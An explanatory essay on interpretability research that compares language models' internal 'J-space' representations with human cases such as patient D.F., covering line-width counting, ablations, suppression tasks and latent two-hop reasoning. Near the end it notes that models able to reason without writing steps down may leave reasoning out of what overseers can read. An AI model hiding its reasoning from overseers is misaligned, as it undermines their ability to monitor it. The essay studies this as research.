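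### How a model counts characters

To break lines correctly, a model must represent how many characters the current line contains. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier model, does this. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the total as a position along a curve in only a few dimensions of the residual stream. Separate features respond to different stretches of the curve, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to different parts of its surroundings. Attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate the distance to the end of the line.

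A circle gives a simplified picture of how this could work. Suppose the model represents a count n as the point at angle nθ, and the line width w as the point at angle wθ, with θ small enough that the points don't go all the way round. The dot product of the two is

cos((w − n)θ),

which is largest when the line is full. If an attention head first rotates the count by 5θ, the result is largest when five characters remain. Several heads with different rotations could together estimate the remaining space.

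The model can then compare this space with the length of the next word. If it represents the two quantities along perpendicular directions, a later component can subtract one from the other with a single weighted sum. If four characters are left and the next word has six letters, the difference is 6 − 4 = 2. A positive difference means the line should break.

This mechanism doesn't require the word "forty-six". The comparison can use the position on the curve directly, whereas a circuit that answers questions in words would first have to translate it. Much of this processing happens in early layers, where J-lens readouts are mostly noise, so the absence of numbers there is weak evidence. But their absence from the middle layers suggests that the model doesn't translate the count into words when it only has to break lines.

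Models probably have many other representations of this kind. The researchers who developed the J-lens used it to read features that a sparse autoencoder had found. Some features matched no small set of words, including one for the variable in a loop that counts down and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. After the researchers excluded features that simply trigger the next token, at most about 15% of features at any layer lay in the J-space by their measure. A feature outside the J-space isn't necessarily used for only one task, since several processes could use information that has no convenient word, so each feature needs its own test, as the character count did.

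### What survives without the J-space?

The swaps test one variable at a time. To see what else a model can do without its J-space, the researchers also removed the strongest contents. At each position in a band of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and set the residual stream's component along each to zero. They spared any token among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to disrupt silent reasoning without stopping the model from giving its answer. They ran this ablation at three strengths, each covering a different range of layers.

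On ordinary text, it changed the model's predictions at relatively few positions. At those positions, the model usually lost something it had worked out from the context. In one passage, the model lost the nationality of the botanist behind a species name and produced a fluent but generic continuation.

The researchers then tested the model on fourteen tasks.

| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
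| Scores stayed at or near normal, even at the heaviest strength | Multiple-choice exam questions; finding the odd one out; finding an answer in a passage; judging sentiment; judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Scores fell well below those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | Decoding a Caesar cipher; completing analogies; summarising; answering open trivia questions; answering questions that require an unstated intermediate fact; translating; writing sonnets |
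| Scores held up much better with written reasoning than without it | School maths problems, in two versions |

The researchers conclude that the model can still classify, compare and extract information, but can't assemble an abstract picture of the context and generate text from it. All five surviving tasks also let the model choose from a small set of answers or copy one from the prompt, which could also explain the result. The exam and trivia questions both test knowledge, but only the exam questions list possible answers. Blindsight patients show a similar contrast between forced choices and open questions. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the model the trivia questions with four options each. If its scores recovered, the ablation would have disrupted its ability to produce the answers more than its knowledge of them.

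Longer answers also give an ablation more chances to do damage. If it had an independent 2% chance of ruining each token, a one-token answer would survive 98% of the time, but a 100-token sonnet would survive only 13% of the time. Length can't explain the whole pattern, because the ablation does less damage to maths answers with written reasoning than to direct answers, which are shorter.

According to the researchers, the maths result occurs because a model that writes down its intermediate results doesn't have to hold them in the J-space. When calculating (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, a model that writes "21" can read that number back as input instead of carrying it through its layers.

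The design of the ablation may also explain some of the difference. The ablation spares the model's most likely next tokens, so it keeps "21" when the model is about to write that number but can remove it when the model computes 21 silently. Written reasoning therefore protects intermediate results in two ways, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

The researchers suggest that a model needs the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whichever operation the context calls for, but not when the computation is automatic. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will need it. They also suggest that one could define a model's automatic tasks as those it can do without the J-space. That definition would be workable, but it would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition rather than a discovery.

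### A boundary between pieces of information or between formats?

In the line-width experiment, the model seems to represent the width both in a local code, which it uses to break lines, and in number words, which it uses to answer questions. If access is judged by the information itself, the width is accessible, because the model can report it and reason from it. If each format is judged separately, the number words are accessible but the local code is not.

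Both descriptions are useful, but they answer different questions. The width is accessible even while the model is only breaking lines, because a question about it would lead the model to use it more generally. The width is therefore not usable only locally. The local code may be, since neither experiment found any other use for it. Block's definition allows this distinction because it applies to states, and two states can have the same content.

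Dehaene and Naccache describe the line-width result as the same information passing from an automatic to an accessible regime on demand. This would be right if the model translates its local code into number words, but the model might instead work out the width afresh from the text. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because the researchers changed only the number words.

A better test would be to change the local code and then ask for the width. If the answer changed along with the line breaks, the model would be using the local code to answer. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* suggests a way to do this without editing the model's activations. It describes "visual illusions", character sequences that disrupt the counting mechanism. Researchers could check whether a sequence that misplaces the line breaks also distorts the reported width. Dehaene and Naccache note that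 an illusion can change what a person sees and reports without changing how they move. A model might show the reverse, with misplaced line breaks and a correct report of the width.

Another experiment shows that the two kinds of representation can change separately. The researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python. This raised "python" in the J-lens readout but barely changed the reading of a Python-code probe whose J-space component had been removed. Real Python code did change the probe's reading. They ran similar tests on verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters, with 24 examples of each property. The instruction to imagine typically moved the J-lens measure by several standard deviations and the probe's reading by no more than about one, while real examples moved the probe's reading by three to six.

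Conversely, a sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the readout. So the J-space can lack a word for a property of the text that the model represents, and it can contain a word for a property that the text doesn't have.

### The same trait in two slots

*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026), which didn't use the J-lens, also provides evidence for a boundary between formats. Bogdan and Lindsey gave the open model Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters. Each character's description was four sentences long and implied one of 15 traits, such as bravery or patience. They recorded the residual stream at the end of every sentence and trained a probe to recover the trait of every character described so far.

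Their probe combined four linear classifiers. For each character, it calculated

scores = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + α₃z₃ + α₄z₄,

where each z is one classifier's scores for the 15 traits, and the weights α add up to one. A separate set of learned parameters for each character determined the weights from the residual stream. The researchers didn't tell the classifiers what to specialise in, but one learned to read the trait of the current character and another the trait of the character just before.

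The weights of these two classifiers correlated at only 0.11. The model therefore represents George's patience along one direction while it reads about George, and along a largely unrelated direction while it reads about Mark, who comes next. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity and prior-entity slots.

The model uses the current-entity slot to answer "Is anyone in the story tall?" or to name the tall character. The prior-entity slot helps it work out who came after Alice, or whether two neighbouring characters have opposite traits. A linear probe can recover Alice's height from the prior-entity slot, but the model doesn't use that slot to answer explicit questions about her height. This rarely matters, because the model can attend back to Alice's own description and read the current-entity slot there.

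The limits of the prior-entity slot may matter in a sentence such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", where the word "food" completes two statements. To keep track of who does what, a model has to represent both statements at that token or soon after it. Several large models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, struggled with questions about such sentences, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer them. The unusual grammar may explain some of the failures. But if the slot's limits caused them, the newer models somehow overcome or avoid those limits.

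These results support drawing the boundary between formats, since a model can use one representation of a trait to answer a question and ignore another representation of it. But the model can use the prior-entity slot for more than one routine task. The slot supports at least two kinds of inference, and the model answers "Who came after Alice?" in words. A model can use a format for one question but not for another, so researchers need to specify the use as well as the representation.

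### Is the local count like blindsight?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the line-width result with blindsight, because in both cases information guides behaviour but is not in a form that the system reports. But when asked, a blindsight patient says he saw nothing, while the model produces an accessible version of the count and can draw an inference from it. In workspace theory's terms, the model's count is closer to preconscious than to subliminal information.

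Climbing stairs is a closer comparison. People adjust their stride to the height of the steps without thinking about it. If asked how high the steps are, they can look down and estimate, but their answer doesn't show that they can access whatever guided their legs.

The language experiment is even less like blindsight. The model has an accessible representation of the language while it continues the passage, and the swap produces a wrong answer rather than "I don't know." That wrong answer is more like the split-brain patient's false explanation for standing up.

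Higher-order theorists explain blindsight by saying that the patient represents the stimulus but doesn't represent himself as seeing it. To apply this to the model, they would have to treat the number in the J-space as representing the model's own state, but "forty-six" describes the line. The readout sometimes includes words about the model's own processing, such as "thinking" and "focused", but usually it doesn't. In some versions of the theory, the higher-order state points to another representation and indicates how reliable it is. The number in the J-space doesn't seem to do this either, since it restates the width in words.

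A simpler explanation is that the question-answering circuits don't read the local code's format. The number words would then describe the same line in a more accessible form, without representing the model's own state. The researchers leave open which explanation is right, but the simpler one is enough to explain the line-width result.

Researchers could test the higher-order account using the sequences that disrupt the counting mechanism. They would compare passages with the same true width, some of which mislead the local count, and look for a separate signal that the count has become unreliable. If changing that signal altered the model's confidence in the width it reported, the model would represent how well it was counting as well as how wide the line was.

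## Does guiding an action count as access?

A model that breaks its lines at the correct column uses the line width to guide what it writes. If guiding an action were enough for access, the width would count as accessed even if the model could do nothing else with it. Cases of brain damage are useful for examining this idea because a person can be unable to describe an object's shape but still able to shape her hand to fit it.

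### Patient D.F. and the two visual systems

In 1988, carbon monoxide from a water heater nearly killed a 34-year-old woman, known as D.F., and damaged her brain. Afterwards she could still see colours and textures, but she had visual form agnosia, which meant she couldn't recognise objects by their shape or identify even simple geometric figures.

*How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* describes a test in which researchers turned a slot in an upright disc to random angles. The angles D.F. reported had little or no relation to the real ones. But she had no difficulty putting her hand or a card into the slot, and video recordings showed her hand starting to turn the right way as soon as it moved. In 1991, Goodale, Milner and colleagues repeated the test with a plaque. D.F. could post it through the slot, but she couldn't hold it at the same angle as the slot while keeping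 her arm still.

*The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) reviews two decades of similar tests with blocks that differ in width but have the same surface area. D.F. can't tell an oblong block from a square one. When researchers ask her to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, her estimates are no better than chance. But when she reaches to pick a block up, her finger and thumb open wider for a wider block before she touches it.

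Researchers measure how much the hand's opening changes with the block's width, using the slope of the line that relates the two. D.F.'s slope was essentially zero when she estimated the width. When she grasped the block, it was clearly positive but shallower than other people's.

She uses the same finger and thumb for both tasks, so a faulty output channel can't explain the difference, as it could for the paralysed chess player. She can also use her hand as a signal, since with her eyes closed she can show a length of 5 centimetres as accurately as people with normal sight.

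Melvyn Goodale and David Milner explained D.F.'s case with their 1992 two-visual-systems hypothesis. Visual signals leave the early visual areas along two main routes. Goodale and Milner proposed that the ventral stream, which runs to the temporal lobe, supports perception, while the dorsal stream, which runs to the parietal lobe, controls actions. In *Two visual systems re-viewed*, Milner and Goodale (2008) explain that both streams process the structure and location of objects but differ mainly in the output systems they serve. D.F.'s most important damage is in the ventral stream.

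Other patients have the opposite problem. Goodale and Milner's 1991 paper notes that some people with parietal damage can't reach accurately for targets they clearly report seeing. Such a patient may miss a cup when she reaches for it and still be able to say where it is. Guiding a skilled movement is therefore not necessary for access, whether or not it is sufficient.

### How strong is the evidence from D.F.?

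D.F. is a less clear-cut case than early accounts suggested. Scans show that her dorsal stream is also damaged, and that the damage has grown since the first scan. Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, report that she reaches and grasps poorly for targets to one side of where she is looking. They consider whether these movements need an intact ventral stream or whether her dorsal damage impairs them. Himmelbach and colleagues found that even in central vision, she was slightly worse at posting cards than 20 people of the same age, and chose less suitable places to grip irregular shapes.

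These findings make it harder to assign her abilities to one stream or the other. They matter less for access, where the only relevant fact is that information she can't report guides her hand. On the tests with blocks, the gap between grasping and estimating is far larger for her than for anyone in the comparison groups.

Thomas Schenk made a more serious objection in 2012. He used a mirror to show D.F. a block that appeared to be within reach, but nothing was there when she closed her hand. Her grip no longer varied with the width of the block. Schenk proposed that her vision of shape is too poor to guide a grasp by itself, and that she normally compensates by feeling where her finger and thumb end up and correcting later attempts. On this view, she is better at grasping blocks than at estimating their width because only grasping gives her feedback.

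Whitwell and colleagues tested this by putting a real block of constant width behind the mirror, while the width of the block D.F. saw varied from trial to trial. She could therefore tell by touch that she had reached something, but not whether she had opened her hand by the right amount. Her grip still varied with the width she saw. In another test, they let her pick up each block just after she had estimated its width, which gave her the feedback that Schenk thought estimation lacked. Her estimates didn't improve.

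Whitwell and his co-authors think that when there is nothing to touch, people only pretend to grasp, and that they base this pretence on what they perceive. In that situation, the grip of people with normal sight varied with the block's width about as steeply as their manual estimates did, and more steeply than in an ordinary grasp. *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia* reaches the same conclusion about pretended grasps. D.F. can't pretend successfully because she doesn't perceive the block's shape.

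This is a good reply to Schenk's claim that she needs accurate feedback. But it also implies that the information in her dorsal stream has a very narrow use, since it can shape a grasp that ends in contact with something but not an almost identical movement that touches nothing.

### Do illusions fool the hand?

D.F.'s case doesn't show that healthy people use separate information for seeing and grasping. In *Size-contrast illusions deceive the eye but not the hand*, Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale (1995) tested 14 people for this separation, using an illusion in which a disc looks larger when surrounded by small circles and smaller when surrounded by large ones. People could pick up the discs, which resembled thin poker chips. The illusion strongly affected their judgements of size, but their grip depended largely on the disc's true size.

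The illusion did affect grasping, although many researchers took this result to mean that it didn't. Dehaene and Naccache cite the study as an example of people acting in one way and reporting in another. But people opened their hands about 1.6 millimetres wider for a disc among small circles than for the same disc among large ones. Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues compared six studies in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, and this was the largest effect on grasping, in a range from 0.95 to 1.6 millimetres. The grasping results were fairly similar across the studies, which differed mainly in how much the illusion affected perception.

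The psychologist Volker Franz and his colleagues argued that the apparent difference between perception and grasping came from how researchers measured perception. People in the 1995 study compared two discs, each surrounded by its own ring of circles, but reached for only one disc at a time. When people compare the two discs directly, the illusion is about 50% larger than the sum of the effects measured by comparing each disc with a neutral one.

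Estimating size with finger and thumb causes a different problem, because people exaggerate. In one study, a disc that was really 1 millimetre larger increased their estimates by about 1.6 millimetres. The opening of the hand in a grasp increases by only about 0.82 millimetres. Suppose an illusion makes a disc look 1 millimetre larger, and both tasks depend on how large it looks. The estimate will then change by 1.6 millimetres and the grip by 0.82, so the illusion will seem to have twice as much effect on perception. To correct for this, researchers divide each effect by the slope for that task:

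corrected effect = measured effect / slope.

In this example, the corrected effect is 1 millimetre for both tasks.

Goodale and his colleagues explained the effect on grasping differently. In the usual display, the small circles are closer to the disc than the large ones are. People can fit their fingers into the wider gap but not the narrower one, so they may open their hands further to clear the small circles as if they were obstacles. Goodale reports that the effect disappeared when his group made the gaps equal. Franz and his colleagues had tried something similar and found that the effect remained.

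In 2016, Kopiske and colleagues, including Franz and Schenk, tested 144 people in four laboratories to try to settle whether the illusion or obstacle avoidance explained how wide people opened their hands. Reviewers accepted the method and predictions before data collection began. The researchers added displays with small circles far from the disc and large circles close to it. If people were avoiding obstacles, they should have opened their hands wider for the large, close circles. Instead, they opened them wider for the small, distant ones, as expected if the illusion affects grasping.

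After correction, the illusion had almost the same effect on grasping as on a standard task in which people matched the disc to one of a series of circles. For each person, the researchers also chose two discs that differed in size but looked about equal in their different surroundings. People's grips followed the discs' apparent size more than their actual size.

The replication is much stronger evidence than the original study, and it suggests that the same estimate of size, or estimates with the same bias, guides both the hand and the report. Smeets and Brenner had already concluded in *10 Years of Illusions* that the 1995 experiment didn't firmly support two visual systems. The replication tested only one illusion, and it doesn't explain D.F.'s performance. But it means the evidence for action without report comes mainly from patients, whose brain damage may have separated processes that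 normally share information.

### Why guiding a movement isn't enough

Block's definition requires information to guide action in the light of a person's goals and instructions. D.F.'s grasp doesn't seem to meet this requirement, even though she picks up a block when asked. She reaches because of the request, and the block's width affects only how far her fingers open. Similarly, the unseen stimuli triggered button presses that people had already prepared.

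When researchers showed D.F. a block, took it away and asked her two seconds later to show how she would have picked it up, her grip no longer varied with the block's width. Other people can still match their grip to the width after 30 seconds. D.F. opened her hand wider for an imaginary orange than for an imaginary strawberry, so she understood the request. Whitwell and his co-authors conclude that she couldn't draw on a memory of the block's shape because she had never perceived it.

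A more direct test would leave the block in front of her and change what its width required her to do. Researchers could ask her to pick up only the wide blocks, or to open her hand furthest for the narrowest one. If she succeeded, the width would influence her choice of action as well as the details of her movement. They would have to rule out the possibility that she was starting to reach, noticing how far her fingers had opened, and choosing on that basis. In that case she would be relying on her own behaviour, like a blindsight patient who hears himself guess.

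Most skilled movement is automatic in this way, but a person can still meet this standard for the information that guides it. A tennis player doesn't decide how far to turn her wrist. She can, however, also use the ball's location to call it out or let it pass, and her access to that location consists in being able to do such things. D.F. can't do anything comparable with the width of a block.

### Acting against what the information prompts

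Exclusion tasks test this requirement. Researchers present information that prompts a particular response, then tell people to give any other response. Information can make a response more likely even if people don't have access to it, but they usually need access to avoid the response deliberately. In the "rea-" task, for example, people who had seen "reason" too briefly to notice it tended to write it even when told not to.

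A simple model separates deliberate use of the word from its automatic influence. Suppose c is the probability that a person can use the word deliberately, and a is the probability that it comes to mind automatically when she can't. If the researchers ask her to write the word she was shown, she can succeed either way. If they ask her to avoid it, she will write it only when it comes to mind automatically and she can't use it deliberately:

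rate when asked to write it = c + (1 − c)a

rate when asked to avoid it = (1 − c)a.

Subtracting the second rate from the first gives c. If people write "reason" 70% of the time when asked to and 20% of the time when asked not to, c is 0.5 and a is 0.4. If they write it 40% of the time under both instructions, c is zero. Because "reason" is a common word, researchers also need to know how often people write it when they haven't been shown it. These estimates depend on the deliberate and automatic influences being independent, which they may not be if a clearer view of the word strengthens both.

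A blindsight patient could do a similar task without reading anything. The experimenter would flash a light in the upper or lower part of his blind field and ask him to name the part where it did not appear. He would score 50% by guessing if the light had no effect on him, higher if he could use its position to follow the instruction, and lower if it simply drew his answer towards it.

A score below 50% would be hard to explain if the patient saw the light and was merely cautious about saying so. Like the people who wrote "reason", he might not realise he was breaking the instruction, but that would also mean he lacked access to the light's position.

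With only two positions, practice could also turn the reversed answer into another routine. Researchers can make this less likely by changing the instruction from trial to trial, so that the patient has to combine the position with the current instruction. Because an exclusion task doesn't require speech, they could also adapt it for animals or robots.

### Can a model control what it represents?

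People can deliberately think about one thing while doing another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests whether models can do something similar. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" was at the top of the J-lens readout in a range of layers, and "fruit", "thinking" and "focused" also appeared. The readout switched to the rest of the word only in the last few layers.

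In another version, the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the same place in the text, the readout contained "nine" and, in later layers, "seven".

The researchers repeated the tests with different instructions. When the prompt didn't mention the target, the target almost never appeared in the readout. But mentioning it without any instruction was nearly as effective as telling the model to focus on it, so the appearance of "orange" is weaker evidence of control than it first seems.

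Instructions to suppress a concept are a better test because they have to overcome the effect of mentioning it. The target appeared in the readout about as often when the model was told not to think about it as when it was only mentioned. People told not to think of a white bear have a similar difficulty. Telling the model that the target was irrelevant to the task worked better. In every model tested, the target then appeared much less often than when it was only mentioned. When a model failed to suppress a thought, the readout sometimes also contained "damn" and words related to failure.

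A question can change what enters the J-space without telling the model to concentrate on anything. In one example, the researchers gave the model a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model correctly supplied "unacceptable", but no word for "adjective" appeared in the readout. When they asked for the part of speech instead, such words appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model used the grammatical information in both cases, but a label for it appeared only when the question asked for one.

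These results show that instructions can control what a model represents, whereas Block's definition concerns whether the information controls what the system does. A model that holds "orange" in its J-space while it copies a sentence about a painting isn't using "orange" to decide what to write. A test of rational control needs a task in which the model has to act on the information, preferably in a way that the information alone wouldn't prompt.

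### Avoiding a word

The same researchers ran an exclusion task of this kind. They gave the model sentences that implied something without naming it, such as one about a trip that included croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They then asked it to name either the country the sentence described or a different one. They used 63 items on which the model normally did both tasks well, giving the implied answer a probability of at least 85% when asked for it and at most 15% when asked to avoid it.

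Next, they removed the J-lens vector for the implied answer, in this case "France", from one of two bands of layers.

| Layers edited (share of the way through the model) | Asked to name the country | Asked to name a different country |
|---|---|---|
| 38–54% | Almost unchanged | About five times as likely to say "France" by mistake |
| 75–92% | Less likely to say "France" | Even less likely to say "France" than before |

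The effect in the later layers is easy to explain, because the vectors there help produce the word itself. The effect in the earlier layers is more surprising. After the edit, the sentence still prompted "France", but the model was less able to suppress the answer. If the edit had only removed the model's information about France, the model should have had no special tendency to name it. The researchers conclude that the model uses the earlier representation to suppress the word.

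Any disturbance might make a very unlikely mistake more common, so the researchers also removed the vector for another item in the same category, using an edit of the same size. This had a significantly smaller effect. However, a fivefold increase can still leave mistakes fairly rare. For example, if the model originally made the mistake 3% of the time, the rate would rise to 15%.

The high starting probability for naming also complicates the comparison. Suppose the edit made the model more likely to say "France" whatever the question. If this raised the probability of the mistake from 3% to 15%, the same change in log-odds would raise the probability of the correct name from 95% to only about 99%. Naming would look unaffected, although the edit had changed both tasks equally. Researchers could check for this by including items that the model names less reliably.

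People who haven't noticed a word can neither report it nor avoid it. The edited model could report the country as well as before but was worse at avoiding it. If the original interpretation is right, report and rational control unexpectedly diverged, and the model would have full access to the country by the first criterion but impaired access by the second.

One reason this can happen is that the model can name the country just by giving the answer that the sentence prompts, whereas avoiding it requires the model to identify the answer, combine it with the instruction and choose something else. A correct answer to a direct question can therefore be closer to a routine response than to the flexible use that Block had in mind.

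### Robots that act and speak

A text-only model produces words whether it is naming a country or avoiding one, so it is hard to compare its actions with its reports as researchers did with D.F. A robot that can move and answer questions allows a closer comparison. Vision-language-action models take camera images and instructions in words and produce movements. Some designs combine a larger, slower component that processes images and language with a smaller, faster one that issues motor commands.

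In such a design, the fast component might estimate a cup's width from the camera image and use that estimate to set how wide the gripper opens. If it sends nothing back to the language component, the robot can't report the estimate. The wiring would create an access boundary like the one Goodale and Milner propose for D.F. The language component might still state the width correctly by estimating it separately from the same image, so a correct answer wouldn't show that the robot could report what guided its gripper.

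To find out whether a robot's movement and speech depend on the same estimate, researchers would need to measure both for the same variable in the same scene. They could vary the width of a cup and use misleading shadows or backgrounds to produce mistakes. On each trial they would record how far the gripper opened before contact, and in a separate run they would ask the robot how wide the cup was. If the gripper opened too far for a cup that the robot described accurately, the two outputs would probably depend on different estimates. If both were wrong in the same direction, they might depend on the same estimate.

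They shouldn't expect the errors to match perfectly, even if both outputs use the same estimate, because each measurement also contains noise. Kopiske and colleagues give a formula for the highest correlation to expect:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

In an earlier experiment on the illusion, the reliability was 0.22 for grasping and 0.47 for perception. The expected correlation between the two across people would therefore have been only about 0.32, even if a single estimate had determined both. Low reliability could also weaken the correlation between a robot's grip errors and its spoken errors, even if both came from the same estimate.

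The researchers would then reverse the usual action, for example by telling the robot to open its gripper wide for narrow cups and only slightly for wide ones, without touching them. A robot trained on ordinary grasps might be unable to make these movements, so they should first check that it can follow the instruction when they tell it each cup's width. If it can, the results distinguish several cases.

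| Ordinary grasp fits the cup | States the width correctly | Follows the reversed instruction | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Width usable only for the routine grasp, as with D.F. |
| Yes | No | Yes | Rational control without report |
| Yes | Yes | No | Report without rational control, perhaps using a separate estimate |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Width available for both, though possibly from separate estimates |

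For the last two cases, researchers could find the representation of width that drives the gripper and replace it with one recorded for a wider cup. If the gripper opened further but the spoken answer stayed the same, the robot would be using something else to answer. If the spoken answer and the reversed movement changed as well, the information that guides its ordinary grasp would also be available for report and rational control.

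## Can a model reason with information it cannot report?

Suppose the robot could also use the cup's width to work out that the cup wouldn't fit on a shelf, and conclude that it should clear some space, but still couldn't say how wide the cup was. The width would then be inside the robot's access boundary by the criterion of reasoning but outside it by the criterion of report.

The choice of criterion matters most for information a model can reason with but not report, because anyone relying on report would miss something that shaped the model's conclusions. Nanda points out that larger and more capable models can do more within a single forward pass, so what they write may leave out more of their reasoning.

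Human experiments haven't supplied a good case of reasoning with information that can't be reported. In a model, however, researchers can study an intermediate conclusion that is strong enough to determine the answer without ever appearing in the text.

### Legs on the animal that spins webs

One of the prompts in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To complete it by reasoning, a model has to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has. Researchers call this two-hop reasoning, and they call the unstated middle term, here the spider, the bridge. The reasoning is latent if the model doesn't write the bridge down. In the notation of *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), each hop is a function, so that

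answer = r₂(r₁(x)).

Here x is the description of the animal, r₁ takes it to "spider", and r₂ takes "spider" to "8".

A correct answer doesn't show that the model took both steps. It might have learned a direct association between spinning webs and having eight legs, and never represented the spider.

Neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word "spider", but Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented it. The word appeared in the J-lens readout in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs an ant has. A direct association between the prompt and the answer can't explain this change, because nothing in the prompt suggests 6.

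The same method worked on reasoning that doesn't involve recalling facts. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model planned to rhyme with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced the planned "fight" with "light," the line ended in "morning light" instead, so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it. In another test, the model had to choose between A and B after reading that its last choice had made it happy or sad. The readout contained words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. When the researchers swapped these representations, the model made the opposite choice.

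Across 50 two-hop prompts, the swap replaced the original bridge with a random one from the same category. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 then gave the answer that fitted the new bridge on 70% of trials, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so on 54%.

The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to check that these successes didn't come from overlap between vectors such as those for "spider" and "8". Swapping the bridges took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to identify the animal first and then use it to find the number.

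### A recent ability

A few years ago it was unclear whether models could combine two facts without writing out their reasoning. In 2024, Sohee Yang and colleagues asked this in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, and Biran and colleagues examined models' limitations in *Hopping Too Late*. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) described the earlier evidence as mixed and inconclusive. They thought the question mattered for oversight because models that couldn't do this would have to write down their reasoning in many complex tasks, and people could read it.

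In one experiment, a model answered every one-hop question correctly and did well on two-hop questions when it wrote out its reasoning, but it got no two-hop questions right when it didn't write out its reasoning.

The ability also seems to take a lot of training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on a very simple two-hop question. The prompt gives three people's birth years, links other people to them by saying who was born in the same year as whom, and asks for the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing would score about 33%. After training on a trillion tokens, transformers with eight billion parameters scored about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing. All the other models scored close to chance.

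Other studies looked for the bridge inside models that succeed. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes puzzles that gave Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, examples pairing a place with the capital of its country, without naming the country. The researchers found evidence that the model inferred the country first, and that only a few attention heads did this. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers trained a model on two-hop facts and used the logit lens to find where the bridge appeared. By the fifth layer, the lens gave the bridge a high probability at the position of the first relation, before the second hop began.

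These studies show that some models use an intermediate concept without stating it, but not that the models are unable to state it. Most models that can reason about spiders, for example, can also say "spider".

### Does the same component support report and reasoning?

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether reasoning depends on the same part of a representation as report does. To do this, they had to find a vector for each bridge without using the J-lens. For each bridge, they collected prompts with different clues to it and different questions about it. For China, one prompt might contain a clue about pandas and a question about the currency, while another might contain a clue about the Great Wall and a question about the capital. They averaged the model's activations over these prompts and subtracted the average for all the bridges, which left a vector for China.

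They then split the vector into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors (the J-space component) and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for only 10–15% of the vector's variance. In 90 two-hop prompts, they swapped one bridge for another using the whole vector, the J-space component or the remainder.

The table compares the results with those of the earlier experiment, in which the model thought of an item, such as a sport, and then named it. The last row gives the results when the researchers swapped the remainder but kept the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values.

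| What the researchers swapped | Report: new item among the top five answers | Reasoning: answer for the new bridge in first place |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The percentages in the two columns aren't directly comparable, because getting an item into the top five is easier than getting it into first place. But within each column, the J-space component had much more effect than the remainder, despite being a much smaller part of the representation.

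The fall from 28% to 6% suggests that most of the remainder's effect on reasoning came through the J-space. When researchers put France into the remainder, later layers can compute "France" from it and write the word into the J-space, where the rest of the model uses it. Holding the J-space fixed prevents this.

Changing only the remainder also creates a conflict, because the J-space still contains China while the remainder represents France. The answer usually follows the J-space, as it does when researchers change the J-space component and leave the remainder alone. Neither result shows what the remainder could do without a conflicting J-space component. The heaviest ablation of the J-space offers some evidence, since it left most of the representation in place and still reduced two-hop accuracy almost to zero. But it removed up to ten directions at every position, so the model may have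 lost more than the bridge.

The remaining 6% corresponds to five successes out of 90 if each prompt supplied one trial, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 2% to 12%. The researchers may not have held fixed some J-lens vectors that also carried the new bridge, such as those for synonyms. Or the model may have reasoned in these cases with a representation that it couldn't use for report.

For concepts like these, report and reasoning largely identify the same content in the models tested. The evidence would be stronger if both tests had used the same items, but the reasoning experiment never asked the model to name the bridge, and the report experiment used things the model had chosen freely. Researchers could make the same swap in two separate runs of each prompt, asking for the capital in one and the name of the country in the other. If swapping the remainder changed the capital but not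 the name, that would be evidence of a gap between reasoning and report.

### A replication on an open model

Nanda and two of his students, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated several of these experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They calculated the J-lens from only 25 passages of text, which should be enough, since the original researchers got good results with ten.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
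|---|---|
| Naming an item after a swap | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Reasoning across languages | Replicated |
| Two-hop facts | The swap worked, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed to replicate |
| Arithmetic | Failed to replicate |

The most important result here is that Nanda found no layers in the two-hop test where swapping the bridge worked better than swapping the answer. There should be some such layers if the model had to infer the answer from the bridge. He suspects that his questions were too easy, because they included pairs such as France and Paris, whose representations may be related in a simple way.

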